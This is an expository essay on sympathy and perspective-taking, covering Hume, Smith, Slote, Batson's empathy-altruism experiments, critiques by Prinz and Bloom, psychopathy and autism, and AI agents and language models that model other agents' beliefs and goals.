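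But people also approve of feelings that they don't share at the time. In Smith's example, a passer-by meets a stranger who has just heard that his father is dead. The passer-by may be busy and feel almost nothing, yet think the stranger's grief entirely proper. Smith explains that the passer-by knows from experience that he would sympathize if he took the time to imagine the loss. This "conditional sympathy" explains approval in much the same way as Hume's claim that the master would admire Brutus if he were closer to him, and it raises the same question about whether approval is a feeling or a belief about one.

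Smith's account also seems to make each observer the standard for everyone else. A timid visitor would approve of the patient's terror, while an old soldier would think it disgraceful. Smith says that a man can judge another's resentment or love only by his own. But he thinks that people adjust to one another, as the patient does when he calms down in company. They learn to see their own troubles in a "candid and impartial light", and they try harder to do so among strangers than among friends.

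From this, Smith developed the idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, approval counts as moral when someone reaches it from this spectator's perspective. People can also judge their own conduct by asking whether the spectator could share the feelings that led them to act.

Sayre-McCord finds the same general structure in Hume and Smith: each distinguishes what people happen to approve of from what deserves approval, and judges the latter from a privileged point of view. But the two can disagree about particular cases. On Hume's account, the visitor judges the surgeon by how the surgeon's character affects his patients and colleagues. On Smith's, the visitor imagines being the surgeon, with the frightened man on the table, and asks whether an onlooker with no stake could go along with the surgeon's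 feelings. Smith also takes the patients into account, but he treats the good or harm that a feeling aims at as a separate question of merit.

### A hospital and a ball

Hume's letter to Smith of July 1759, with its joke that a hospital would be more entertaining than a ball, was aimed at this account of approval. (Electronic Enlightenment's *Letter listing for 1750–1759* dates the letter to 28 July.) The argument behind the joke is roughly as follows:

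1. Approving of something is always pleasant.
2. According to Smith, approving of someone's feelings consists in sympathizing with them.
3. So sympathy must always be pleasant, even with grief.
4. But sharing someone's grief is painful.

Smith had already given a possible answer to this in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where he writes that sympathetic sorrow hurts, but that the pleasure of being able to share a friend's feelings more than makes up for it. In a footnote to the second edition of 1761, he explicitly distinguished two emotions in the observer. The first is the shared feeling, which may be painful. The second arises when the observer notices that his feeling agrees with the other person's. Approval properly consists in this second emotion, which is always pleasant.

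This removes the contradiction. *Sympathy for Whom?* (Muller, 2016) finds four objections to Smith in the letter and argues that his system can answer all of them. It is less clear that people feel the pleasant emotion. Smith's best evidence concerns the person receiving sympathy, such as a man who is relieved to tell a friend about his troubles, or one who is mortified when nobody laughs at his jokes. His evidence about the observer is weaker. A visitor who becomes so frightened that he has to leave the room presumably agrees with the patient that the irons are terrifying, but he doesn't seem to get any pleasure from agreeing.

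### Slote's warmth and chill

Michael Slote, a present-day philosopher, thinks that observers approve of kindness because they can feel it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, an observer empathizes with the person who acts and picks up whether he acted out of empathic concern for someone else. If he did, the observer feels a reflective warmth towards him, which is moral approval. If he didn't, the observer feels a chill, which is disapproval. The visitor would then approve of the surgeon for caring about his patient, whatever the operation achieved. Slote could also easily explain virtue in rags, because a kind man still cares about others when he is in a dungeon.

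Slote also does without a general point of view. He thinks people have a stronger duty to help their own family, or a child in front of them, than to help people far away, so he treats empathy's similar partiality as support for his theory. Critics reply that nobody's moral intuitions support all of empathy's biases, which include a preference for attractive people. Slote would need a way to separate the acceptable biases from the others, which would be a correction much like Hume's.

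They also doubt that empathic concern is the only good motive. Suppose the surgeon has operated so often that he feels little for any patient, but gets up at three in the morning because he believes it is his duty. Most people would admire him, although they would sense no concern in him.

The chill is puzzling too, because an observer who empathized with a torturer enjoying his work would presumably feel enjoyment. To feel a chill, the observer has to notice that the torturer lacks concern for his victim and react to this from his own point of view, so he is no longer sharing the torturer's feelings.

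### Earthquakes and dull surgeons

An earthquake causes enormous suffering, and people sympathize with the victims, but nobody thinks the earthquake acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses natural disasters to argue that Hume can't easily explain the difference between thinking something bad and thinking it morally wrong.

Hume could reply in two ways. He held that people morally judge only lasting qualities of mind, and an earthquake has no mind. He also held that the pleasure or pain of considering a character is a special kind of feeling, different from what people feel about inanimate objects, just as enjoying music is different from enjoying wine. The encyclopedia describes this appeal to a special feeling as unsatisfying, and calling the feeling special does seem to label the difference without explaining it.

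Restricting moral judgement to minds explains why we don't blame earthquakes, but not why we don't blame people for being stupid. Suppose that two surgeons lose equally many patients, one because he is slow-witted and the other because he doesn't care. Both have lasting mental qualities that tend to cause pain. People would be sorry that the slow-witted man had become a surgeon, but they would blame the careless one. Hume accepts that his theory puts both qualities in the same class. He lists a "blundering understanding" among the imperfections of character, and adds that many men would rather admit to the greatest crimes than be suspected of it. That may be true, but it shows that people are ashamed of stupidity, not that others blame them for it.

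Sayre-McCord suggests that a follower of Hume could treat the reason for a feeling as part of the feeling. Anger at a man because he hurt someone differs from distress that someone is hurt, and no sane person feels such anger towards an earthquake. This is more promising, but the follower would then have to explain why carelessness is a reason for anger and slow-wittedness isn't. Smith can explain this more easily. An observer who imagines being the slow-witted surgeon finds a man doing his best and can share his feelings, but can't share the careless surgeon's indifference. An earthquake has no feelings for an observer to share or reject.

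### Why should anyone care what the spectator feels?

Suppose everybody would disapprove of the careless surgeon from the general point of view. He might still ask why he should mind. People who blame him assume that he has broken a standard he is in some sense already committed to, not merely that he has annoyed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if moral judgement were only a description of how others react, it would be "a glorified form of peer pressure". Hume could answer that these reactions come from the general point of view, but the surgeon could ask why that point of view has any authority over him.

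The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views on why Hume's general point of view has authority. Sayre-McCord thinks it has authority because it prevents the conflicts that arise when everyone judges from his own position. Jacqueline Taylor thinks its authority comes from a process of social discussion that requires good judgement, while Cohon thinks people who judge from the general point of view are most likely to form true moral beliefs. In Abramson's view, people who adopt it can see whether a trait helps its owner to act properly in his relationships and social roles. Philip Reed denies that Hume made it the standard of virtue.

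Most of these answers explain why people should want a common standard for judging one another. They do less to show why a particular person should follow it when he could gain by breaking it. Hume treated this as a separate question in the *Enquiry*. He thought that a moral theory could do no good unless it showed that each person's duties were also in his true interest, and he argued that kindness and honesty usually are. But he also considered a "sensible knave", who is honest in general and cheats whenever it is safe. Hume admitted that if such a man felt no reluctance to cheat, it would be hard to find an argument to convince him.

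Some philosophers think Smith has a better answer, because his observer must take up other people's perspectives and not just react to them. Karsten Stueber argues that people implicitly commit themselves to the impartial spectator's perspective in the way they ordinarily make sense of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't set out his argument in detail, but it might apply to the surgeon like this. He expects others to see why he does what he does, which they can do only by imagining themselves in his place and finding his reasons intelligible. He understands them the same way. If he wants his reasons to make sense to people who don't share his interests, he already accepts a standpoint that doesn't depend on those interests, so when they blame him, they appeal to a standard he uses himself.

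Remy Debes, Samuel Fleischacker and others argue that taking up another person's perspective in Smith's way itself involves treating that person as having a dignity that others must respect. Immanuel Kant had based such respect on people's ability to reason, and these philosophers extend it to people's feelings. On this view, the careless surgeon can't fully enter into his patient's fear and still regard it as unimportant.

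The expert torturer is a difficulty for this second argument, since he imagines his victim's suffering in detail without respecting the victim at all. Its defenders could say that he isn't taking the victim's perspective in Smith's sense, because he never asks whether the victim's resentment is justified. But then the respect seems to come from asking that question, not from imagining what the victim feels. Stueber's argument has more force against the torturer if he tries to justify himself to others, and less against Hume's knave, who would rather nobody understood what he was doing.

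## Does taking another's perspective make people act better?

A visitor may agree that the patient deserves a more careful surgeon and still go home without doing anything. If he does pay for a better surgeon, he may do it for the patient's sake or because he can't bear to listen to the screams. Hume thought that strong enough sympathy leads to goodwill, but he relied only on everyday observation. Since about 1980, Daniel Batson and his colleagues have tried to settle the question by experiment.

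### Helping for whose sake?

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the empathy-altruism hypothesis that feeling empathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Batson uses "empathy" to mean empathic concern, which he measures by asking people how compassionate, tender or soft-hearted they feel. A goal is ultimate if someone wants it for its own sake. A visitor who pays for a better surgeon just to stop a patient's screams wants the patient's recovery only as a means to his own comfort, so the recovery is not his ultimate goal.

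The helper usually feels better afterwards whatever his motive, so his relief doesn't show that he helped in order to feel better. Batson also doesn't claim that concern always leads to help, because people weigh their concern against the drawbacks of helping.

Those who think that all helping is selfish can explain the effect of concern in several ways. People might help to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, to avoid guilt or other people's disapproval, or to gain praise or pleasure. Batson tests these explanations by giving people an easier way to reach the selfish goal. As In-Mind's *Altruism* explains, walking away from a suffering person may make someone feel better without helping that person. If people who feel concern only want to feel better, they should help less when it is easy to leave.

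### Elaine and the electric shocks

The best-known test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, dates from 1981. Women students watched another student, Elaine, on what they thought was closed-circuit television. It was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She tried to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, which she clearly found very unpleasant. After the second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. An assistant then suggested that the student watching might take her place.

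Some students could leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary how much concern the students felt, the experimenters showed each one a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different.

| | Took Elaine's place when leaving was easy | Took Elaine's place when leaving was hard |
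|---|---|---|
| Elaine was different (low concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was similar (high concern) | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine was unlike the students, a majority of them helped only when they would otherwise have to keep watching her. When she was similar to them, nearly all helped even when they were free to leave. Batson had predicted this pattern. However, each group had only eleven women, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person.

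Nobody asked these students to imagine how Elaine felt, so the experiment is evidence about concern, and it bears on perspective-taking only if perspective-taking produces concern. Later experiments in the series did ask people to imagine how someone felt, and those who felt concern again helped when they could easily have left.

The pattern did not hold when the experimenters told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a good deal of concern for Elaine then tended to leave if they could. Batson can reply that they still wanted to help her but that their fear of pain outweighed this desire. That is reasonable, but it means the motive he discovered is fairly easy to outweigh.

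### Could the helpers still have been selfish?

Students who felt concern for Elaine might have expected to keep worrying about her after they left, as most people would if they walked out of a room where their mother was suffering. Leaving would then not have been an escape, and even a selfish person would have stayed to help. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put a victim out of their minds. People who felt concern still helped more, even when they expected to forget her easily.

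Fear of disapproval also does not seem to explain the results. In two experiments, people who felt more concern helped more, even when they believed nobody would know their decision. Guilt is harder to rule out through secrecy, since people can blame themselves in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Batson's tests of explanations based on punishment, including guilt, also favoured altruism.

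Another possibility is that people help because they look forward to sharing the victim's happiness when things improve. In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), people could choose whether to hear an update about a person in need. The experimenters told them that the chance of good news was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. People hoping to share the victim's joy should have been keener to hear the update when good news was more likely, but the results did not follow that pattern.

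Cialdini and his colleagues raised a different objection in 1997. They suggested that people who feel concern for someone also feel at one with that person, and that this oneness makes them help. If the boundary between two people has partly disappeared, helping the other is a way of helping oneself. To measure oneness, they asked people to choose among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles, and to rate how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the person in need. In three studies, oneness seemed to account for the helping, and concern added nothing. Batson's group found faults in the method, and in two experiments designed to avoid them, concern again had a clear effect.

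The objection also has a philosophical weakness. If Sophia saves money at 30 for her old age, she is acting selfishly because she is the old woman who will spend it. But someone who chooses heavily overlapping circles probably means that she feels close to Elaine or resembles her, not that she and Elaine are one person.

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known selfish explanation could account for all the evidence. The encyclopedia entry is more cautious, because people who helped in private might have expected an all-knowing God to punish them for refusing, especially if they felt for the person. Nobody has systematically tested this. It seems a strained explanation of why a student would care more about Elaine when they share interests, but the experiments do not rule it out.

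The evidence on the link between concern and helping is more encouraging. Many of the early experiments were small, and psychologists have since found that results of this kind often fail to replicate. But in 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues published a preregistered study of 680 online participants that found clear support for the link.

### How much does imagining add?

Many of these experiments compare people told to imagine the victim's feelings with people told to stay objective, so it is unclear which instruction makes the difference. To find out, McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, collected 177 results from 85 papers and measured differences in reported concern in standard deviations.

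| Comparison | Results | Difference in concern | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other against staying objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine-self against staying objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| No instructions against staying objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine-other against imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Imagine-other against no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

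Compared with people who had no instructions, those who tried to stay objective felt clearly less concern, while those who tried to imagine the victim's feelings felt hardly any more. So most of the difference between the "high empathy" and "low empathy" groups in such experiments arises because trying to stay objective reduces the concern people would otherwise feel.

The largest difference in the table is probably too large. Of the 107 results behind it, 90 were statistically significant. That is more than studies of that size should produce, which suggests that some non-significant results were never published. One correction method reduces the difference from 0.68 to 0.05. McAuliffe and colleagues think this goes too far, because people given no instructions also felt more concern than people told to stay objective, and imagining the victim's feelings is unlikely to remove that extra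 concern.

This does little to weaken Batson's hypothesis, since the groups still differed in how much concern they felt. But it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make people kinder by telling them to take other people's perspectives. The volunteers may not have tried very hard. Longer compassion training has increased helping, so people can perhaps learn to feel more concern than they usually do.

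What people do after taking another's perspective depends on what they were asked to imagine. Batson and colleagues let people decide whether they or someone else would get the more attractive of two tasks. According to *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions*, people were more likely to give up the better task after imagining the other person's feelings, but not after imagining themselves in that person's place. This result casts some doubt on the common advice to ask how you would like it yourself.

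In *Empathy and Prosocial Learning*, people had to learn by trial and error which of two options would benefit a real person in need. Across three experiments with 1,188 participants, attempts to increase their empathy had no effect on how well they learned. There was evidence that people who felt more concern learned better, but it did not show that concern was the reason. Kind people may both feel more concern for a stranger and try harder at the task.

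### The girl on the waiting list

Even a sincere wish to help one person can lead people to treat others unfairly. In the second experiment in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995), participants heard about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill girl waiting for treatment. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a better claim. About a third of those who had tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

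In the other experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned workers to pleasant or unpleasant tasks. Those who felt concern for one worker were more likely to favour that worker. Like the other participants, they still said that favouritism was less fair and less moral than treating the workers alike.

Batson therefore distinguishes altruism from morality. Someone who wants Sheri to have the treatment wants something good for her, but the other children on the list want it too, and the participants had not heard from them. Fairness requires considering those children even if nobody has heard them interviewed.

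If imagining adds little to people's ordinary concern, as the meta-analysis suggests, most people who simply heard Sheri's story would probably have felt much as the "high empathy" group did. The waiting-list experiment would then show less about the dangers of perspective-taking than about how trying to be objective can make people fairer. McAuliffe and colleagues similarly suggest telling judges and jurors to remain objective. In an earlier experiment, mock jurors felt sorrier for badly injured plaintiffs and were more likely to hold the defendant liable, although the evidence against him was the same.

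### Taking the enemy's point of view

Sheri was a stranger, but nobody had any reason to dislike her. People often feel less for members of another group, and may enjoy that group's misfortunes and resent its successes if the two groups are competing. Some studies find that perspective-taking reduces prejudice.

Taking the other side's perspective during an ongoing conflict can have the opposite effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Cikara and colleagues on meetings between members of opposed groups. Friendly contact can increase each side's empathy for the other. But if members of the more powerful group try to take the other side's perspective, they may start to think about how the other side sees them, which can stop the empathy from developing. Members of the weaker group may come away with more negative stereotypes than before.

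This makes sense if the other side really thinks badly of you. A landlord who imagines the meeting as his tenants see it may conclude that they think he is greedy. He may well be right, and he will probably not like them any better for it.

Bruneau and Saxe had more success in 2012 when they asked members of the weaker group to describe the difficulties of their lives and members of the dominant group to put what they had heard into their own words. This improved attitudes, though not for long. The dominant group didn't have to guess what the others thought, and the weaker group was heard, which it may have wanted more than another chance to understand its opponents.

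McAuliffe and colleagues looked for the same danger in their meta-analysis of laboratory studies. Compared with receiving no instructions, imagining a victim's feelings seemed to reduce concern when the victim belonged to an out-group. But the effect did not appear in the much larger set of studies that compared imagining with staying objective, and they think it was probably a false positive. The damage in real conflicts may depend on meeting people who can judge you.

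### Prinz and Bloom against empathy

The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom think such failures are a reason to stop relying on empathy in moral matters. Both use the word for feeling what another person feels. Prinz's argument from bias goes roughly like this:

1. A good moral guide should respond to things that matter morally, such as how badly someone has been wronged.
2. Empathy responds more readily to people who are attractive, nearby or similar to ourselves, and to suffering that catches our attention.
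3. These things usually make no moral difference.
4. So empathy is a poor moral guide, and we should rely more on emotions such as anger, guilt and shame.

Bloom adds an argument about numbers in *Against Empathy* (2016):

1. Empathy works like a spotlight, picking out one person, especially one we can identify, and leaving everyone else in the dark.
2. Many moral decisions depend on how many people they affect. A vaccination programme may save thousands of children and seriously harm one.
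3. Someone guided by empathy will think about the harmed child, because nobody can point to the particular children whom the vaccine saved.
4. We can care about people without sharing their feelings.
5. So we should replace empathy with compassion guided by reason.

Bloom also argues that empathy can encourage violence, because people who feel the suffering of their own side may want to hurt those they hold responsible.

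The facts about bias are well established, and Hume had already seen the problem when he asked people to correct for distance. The conclusions are more doubtful. Neither argument counts for much against perspective-taking, since a person can work out how a situation looks to someone else without sharing their feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, sharing a feeling does not by itself seem to make people more willing to help, whereas perspective-taking and concern are associated with more cooperation and charitable giving. This supports Bloom's claim that compassion does not require shared feeling.

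Batson's waiting-list study is harder for Bloom to accommodate. It measured concern, and concern for Sheri led people to treat the other children unfairly. So compassion, like empathy, seems to focus on some people at the expense of others. Bloom says that reason must guide compassion, and the Buddhist compassion he admires takes meditation and a good deal of discipline to develop. But the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu propose to treat empathy in the same way, by using reflection to correct its known faults. If reason can guide compassion, we need a further argument that it can't guide empathy.

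Prinz's alternative, anger, has a similar problem. People are usually angrier about an insult to their own country than about a massacre in another. Anger is also the dangerous emotion in Bloom's example of violence, since a man who only shared the pain of the victims on his own side might just weep with them.

The psychologist Jamil Zaki questions whether the biases belong to empathy at all. He thinks that people often choose whether to empathize, and that many apparent limits on empathy come from their reluctance to do so. For example, someone may avoid the hospital because he knows he would give the patients money if he saw them. His lack of feeling for them is then partly his own doing, and he could change it by going in. But he needs a reason to go in, and he won't get one from empathy for patients he has avoided. A belief that they matter as much as his friends could supply the reason,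 which would partly support Bloom's view.

### People who give to strangers

If empathy made people partial, those who make great sacrifices for strangers should have less of it than most people. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their donations, and 176 members of the public. They studied shared feeling specifically, so their work bears directly on Bloom's argument.

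The effective altruists reported giving away about 16 per cent of their income and the organ donors about 10 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the public. Both groups also reported volunteering more. The effective altruists scored higher on measures of reasoning, and the organ donors scored higher on measures of empathy.

But people with more empathy were also more willing to help impartially and to help where it would do the most good, and so were people who reasoned better. Empathy and reasoning ability each predicted this willingness independently, and the most impartial people were often strong in both.

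This is hard to reconcile with the claim that empathy in itself makes people favour those close to them. But Law and colleagues did not change anybody's empathy, so they can't show that it caused the generosity. Giving a kidney to a stranger might change how a person responds to other people's pain. Bloom could also say that people with both abilities use reason to control their empathy. But if people reason better without empathy, he would still have to explain why those with more of it did better.

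### Knowing, feeling and caring

An expert torturer seems to know what his victim feels without caring, and perhaps without feeling any of it. Zaki (2016) finds that working out another person's state and sharing it are largely independent. Psychologists have studied psychopathy and autism as possible cases where one of these abilities is weak and the other is not.

On the usual account, psychopaths know what others feel but don't share it. They respond weakly to frightened and sad faces, but don't have the difficulties with perspective-taking that psychologists associate with autism. In 1995 James Blair reported that they failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most people think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only if a rule forbids it. Blair suggested that other people's distress normally inhibits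 violence, and that someone without this inhibition never learns the distinction.

Later findings are more mixed. In 2012 Aharoni and colleagues had offenders sort a list of acts into moral and conventional violations. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though offenders with more of the emotional and antisocial traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse. Some researchers now think that psychopaths understand that an act is wrong but don't care. Others suspect a general lack of strong feeling, or poor practical reasoning, since many psychopaths also neglect their own interests.

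It isn't clear that psychopaths take other people's perspectives normally. In the studies McAuliffe and colleagues review, psychopaths could imagine themselves in another person's place when asked, but did not do it spontaneously. When they tried to imagine the other person's feelings, their brains did not respond in the typical way. This might mean that they can take another's perspective but seldom bother, or that they can imagine only themselves in pain. If the second is right, they lack some of the knowledge they are usually thought to have.

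Autistic people are supposed to be the opposite of psychopaths, in that they have trouble seeing things from another's point of view but do not lack concern. They generally distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, and do not share psychopaths' difficulty living by their society's moral standards. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that a moral agent therefore does not need empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she considered only imaginative perspective-taking, and that autistic people seem able to pick up some emotions from other people's faces. They might be responding to distress in the way Blair thought psychopaths could not.

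Some studies have found that autistic people are less flexible in judging how serious an offence is, particularly when someone did harm by accident, though other researchers dispute how much this shows. If the finding is right, it suggests that perspective-taking has the more modest role of helping people judge blame. A bystander can see that a man with a crushed foot needs help without imagining anyone's point of view. But the bystander has to know what the porter who dropped a table on the foot thought he was doing to decide how much to blame him.

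## Artificial agents that use themselves as a model of others

A bystander who wants to know what the porter thought he was doing can reason from what he knows about porters, or imagine carrying the table himself. Programmers have a similar choice when they write software that has to predict another agent. They can give it a method for working out goals from behaviour, or let it reuse its own decision-making process. The second option resembles what philosophers call simulation, and some of the designers borrowed the idea from them.

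### Goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts instead with a record of what an agent observed and did, and looks for rewards that would explain the behaviour. Usually many different rewards would explain it, so the method needs further assumptions to choose between them. For example, a man who always takes the stairs may want the exercise or be afraid of the lift.

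The observing program needs no goals of its own for this, just as the clerk can forecast a patient's fear without imagining the operation. But *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) points out that somebody first has to prepare the record by picking out the agent and labelling what it saw and did.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the observer's own policy instead. Each player in a game has a neural network that takes in the player's situation and goal and produces an action. To predict the other player's action, the player runs its own network, unchanged, on the other's situation and a guess at the other's goal. If the prediction is wrong, the player revises the guess. This is close to Goldman's version of simulation, and it works only as far as the two players would act alike if they had the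 same goal.

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an agent imagines swapping places with another and uses its own past experience to estimate how good the other's situation would be for itself. It then gives this estimate some weight in its decisions. This is imagine-self perspective-taking, so it goes wrong if the other agent has different preferences. The designers also had to code the swap by hand.

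*EMOTE* (2023) describes a way round the first problem. Suppose an agent that wants green pellets is watching one that wants red pellets. A second network learns to alter the scene so that the observer, acting on its own values, would make the same move as the other agent. Here, it does this by turning the red pellets green. The observer can't work out f(situation, other) directly, so it looks for a changed situation in which f(changed situation, self) gives the same answer. A visitor who doesn't mind surgery but is terrified of spiders could do much the same by imagining the irons as spiders. He would understand why the patient wants to get off the table, but not what is frightening about the irons.

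Programs that use themselves as a model of others are still fairly rare. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) notes that Bayesian models of other minds could start from the self, but that nobody seems to have published one that does.

### Finding the other agent

All these programs start with the other agent already identified. Kuhn and colleagues want a program to identify other agents for itself, which is hard because any physical event might be an agent's doing. They ask, "Did the apple *want* to fall off the table?" They suggest that a program can treat something as an agent if a variation on the program's own way of acting predicts what that thing does.

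The system starts as a copy of an agent that has already learned a game. The copy has one network that turns an observation into an internal description of the state of the world, another that predicts the state that each action would lead to, and a third that estimates how good states are. It then watches a different agent at work, without any labels for the agent or its actions. For each pair of successive observations, the system:

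1. encodes the first observation as a state, as the supposed agent might perceive it;
2. predicts the next state for each action the agent might take;
3. estimates how much the agent would value each action, and turns these values into probabilities, so that it expects the agent to prefer what it values;
4. averages the predictions, giving each one the probability of its action;
5. compares the result with the state that it encodes from the second observation.

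In symbols, the fourth step is

`p*(s_next | s_now, A) = Σ P(a) × q′(s_next | s_now, a)`

where *A* is the assumption that an agent is acting, *P(a)* is the probability of action *a*, and *q′* is the prediction of what that action would lead to. The sum runs over all possible actions. The main loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

`L_KL = D_KL[ p(s_next | o_next) ‖ p*(s_next | s_now, A) ]`

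It is the mismatch between the world's new state, as encoded from the next observation *o*, and the state the system expected if an agent with these perceptions and values were choosing. *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical.

A simplified case with only two moves, left and right, shows how this separates agents from other moving things. If the system values left at 1 and right at 0, the usual formula gives left a probability of 73 per cent. The mismatch is about 0.31 when the thing it is watching goes left. If the thing keeps going left, the system can raise the value of left to 3, which raises the probability to 95 per cent and lowers the mismatch to 0.05. But if the thing moves at random, no choice of values can bring the average mismatch below 0.69, so attributing a goal to it doesn't help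 to predict it.

The full loss adds four penalties. One discourages the system from spreading probability evenly over all the actions. The other three grow as the weights of the three networks move away from those of the original agent. This is rather like Epley's account of how people take another's perspective, since the system starts from its own view and is penalised for each adjustment.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the system in a 15-by-15 grid. The original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food. The agent it watched had learned to reach the lower-left edge, and a decoy moved at random beside it. To test what the system had learned, they let it play the edge game itself, choosing moves by the values it had inferred. Over five runs, after 35 episodes, it did far better than a random walk and came close to the agent it had watched. It could not have done this by imitating the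 decoy, so it had in effect told the two apart.

The researchers present this as a test of feasibility. The grid is small and fully visible to the system. The only real agent has a fixed policy, and the researchers chose a prior agent with a similar structure by hand. They haven't tested how quickly performance falls as the two agents become less alike, or how much the results depend on the penalty weights. They also report no comparison with a system that started from random weights, so we can't tell how much the copied self contributed. Heading for one corner is a simple policy, and such a system might have learned it too.

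Kuhn and colleagues trace their idea to Gordon's simulation theory. Their system can check whether the observer is a suitable model, which simulation theorists have found hard to provide. If it tried to model a suspension bridge, Dennett's example of something a person could pretend to be, it would detect that its own way of acting predicted the bridge badly. However, the system alters the copied networks until they fit, rather than running its own decision-making on pretended inputs and then returning to itself.

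It doesn't share or care about anything either. The paper describes the present task as purely epistemic. The hope is that a later system will combine its own policy with those of the agents around it, and so tend to care for them. But knowing what other agents want doesn't guarantee caring for them, since an expert torturer would also find that knowledge useful.

### A helper that knows how Alice differs

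Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, had already compared a helper that assumes other people are like itself with one that keeps track of how they differ. Their example is Alice, who has panic disorder and agoraphobia and walks to work because she can't face a crowded bus. A helper that assumes Alice shares its model of the world recommends the crowded bus, which is the fastest route. The other helper knows that a different bus is nearly empty and that Alice thinks it is always full. It therefore plans to tell her that the bus is empty so that she can take it.

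They call the first helper "sympathetic" because it follows the Golden Rule by assuming that others want what it would want. This is closest to imagining oneself in Alice's place, and is neither Humean sympathy nor empathic concern.

The second helper stores statements such as "Alice believes that the bus is full". To reason as Alice would, it removes the words "Alice believes that" and plans with what is left. Shvo and McIlraith count the helper as empathetic enough for a task if the best plans it finds this way are exactly the best plans Alice could find. This is a sensible standard, because the helper needs to model correctly only those of Alice's beliefs that affect the task. The helper can also reason from Alice's belief about the bus while knowing that the belief is false, which Hume's account of opinions could not allow for.

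Forty people read twelve scenarios and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the helper had taken Alice's perspective. The empathetic helper averaged 4.21 and the other 1.72. A large gap was to be expected, because the other helper sent a woman with agoraphobia onto a crowded bus. The study shows that people notice when a helper ignores such differences. It doesn't show that a helper can discover them, because the researchers wrote Alice's beliefs into the program and assumed that they had her preferences right. They studied only the cognitive part of empathy and left feelings for later work. They add that the same knowledge could help a program to manipulate her.

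### Language models and the oat milk

Researchers have also tried to get language models, which produce text in reply to a written prompt, to take a character's perspective. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who fills a cup with whole milk, which a man swaps for oat milk while she isn't looking. When researchers asked which milk the woman believed she was serving, models of the time often answered oat milk, much as three-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box.

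Wilf and colleagues took their remedy, SimToM, from simulation theory. A first prompt asks the model which events the woman knows about. A second gives it only those events and asks the question. They tried this on two collections of false-belief stories, ToMi and BigToM, with two possible answers to each question. These are the results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period:

| Method | Correct on ToMi | Correct on BigToM |
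|---|---|---|
| Asking the question directly | 67% | 41% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 56% |
| SimToM, with two prompts | 81% | 71% |
| Both steps in a single prompt | 59% | 51% |
| Second step only, with events selected by people | 96% | 96% |

The last row shows that most of the difficulty was in working out what the character knew. Once that is done, the model has hardly any perspective-taking left to do, because nothing in the shortened story conflicts with what the woman believes.

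A person simulating the woman would have to keep the oat milk out of their reasoning while still knowing about it, whereas SimToM removes it from the text. SimToM also does little to represent the woman's aims, which simulation theorists include too. Wilf and colleagues accept that real perspective-taking often means adding what a story leaves out. On 30 questions about real-life texts, GPT-3.5 sometimes filled such gaps sensibly, for instance by adding that someone who hadn't answered a message was busy with schoolwork, but at other times it made things up.

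Jeon and Lee (2026) argue in *PICTURE* that hiding events is a mistake, partly because models sometimes remove the wrong ones. They leave the whole story in place and ask the model to write out what the character does and does not know before it answers. With this method, GPT-3.5 got 86 per cent of the BigToM false-belief questions right, compared with 70 per cent with SimToM. The later GPT-4o got 96.5 per cent right, compared with 91.5 per cent with SimToM. Their method is closer to what the visitor has to do when he knows that the surgeon is sober and the patient thinks otherwise.

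Newer models do well on many such tests even without special prompts. On the false-belief stories in *OmniToM* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 55. Size seems to matter more generally. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 models by Trott and colleagues, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters could be expected to know. But in a survey for *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Nguyen found that models matched people on some tests and then failed when researchers made simple changes to the tests.

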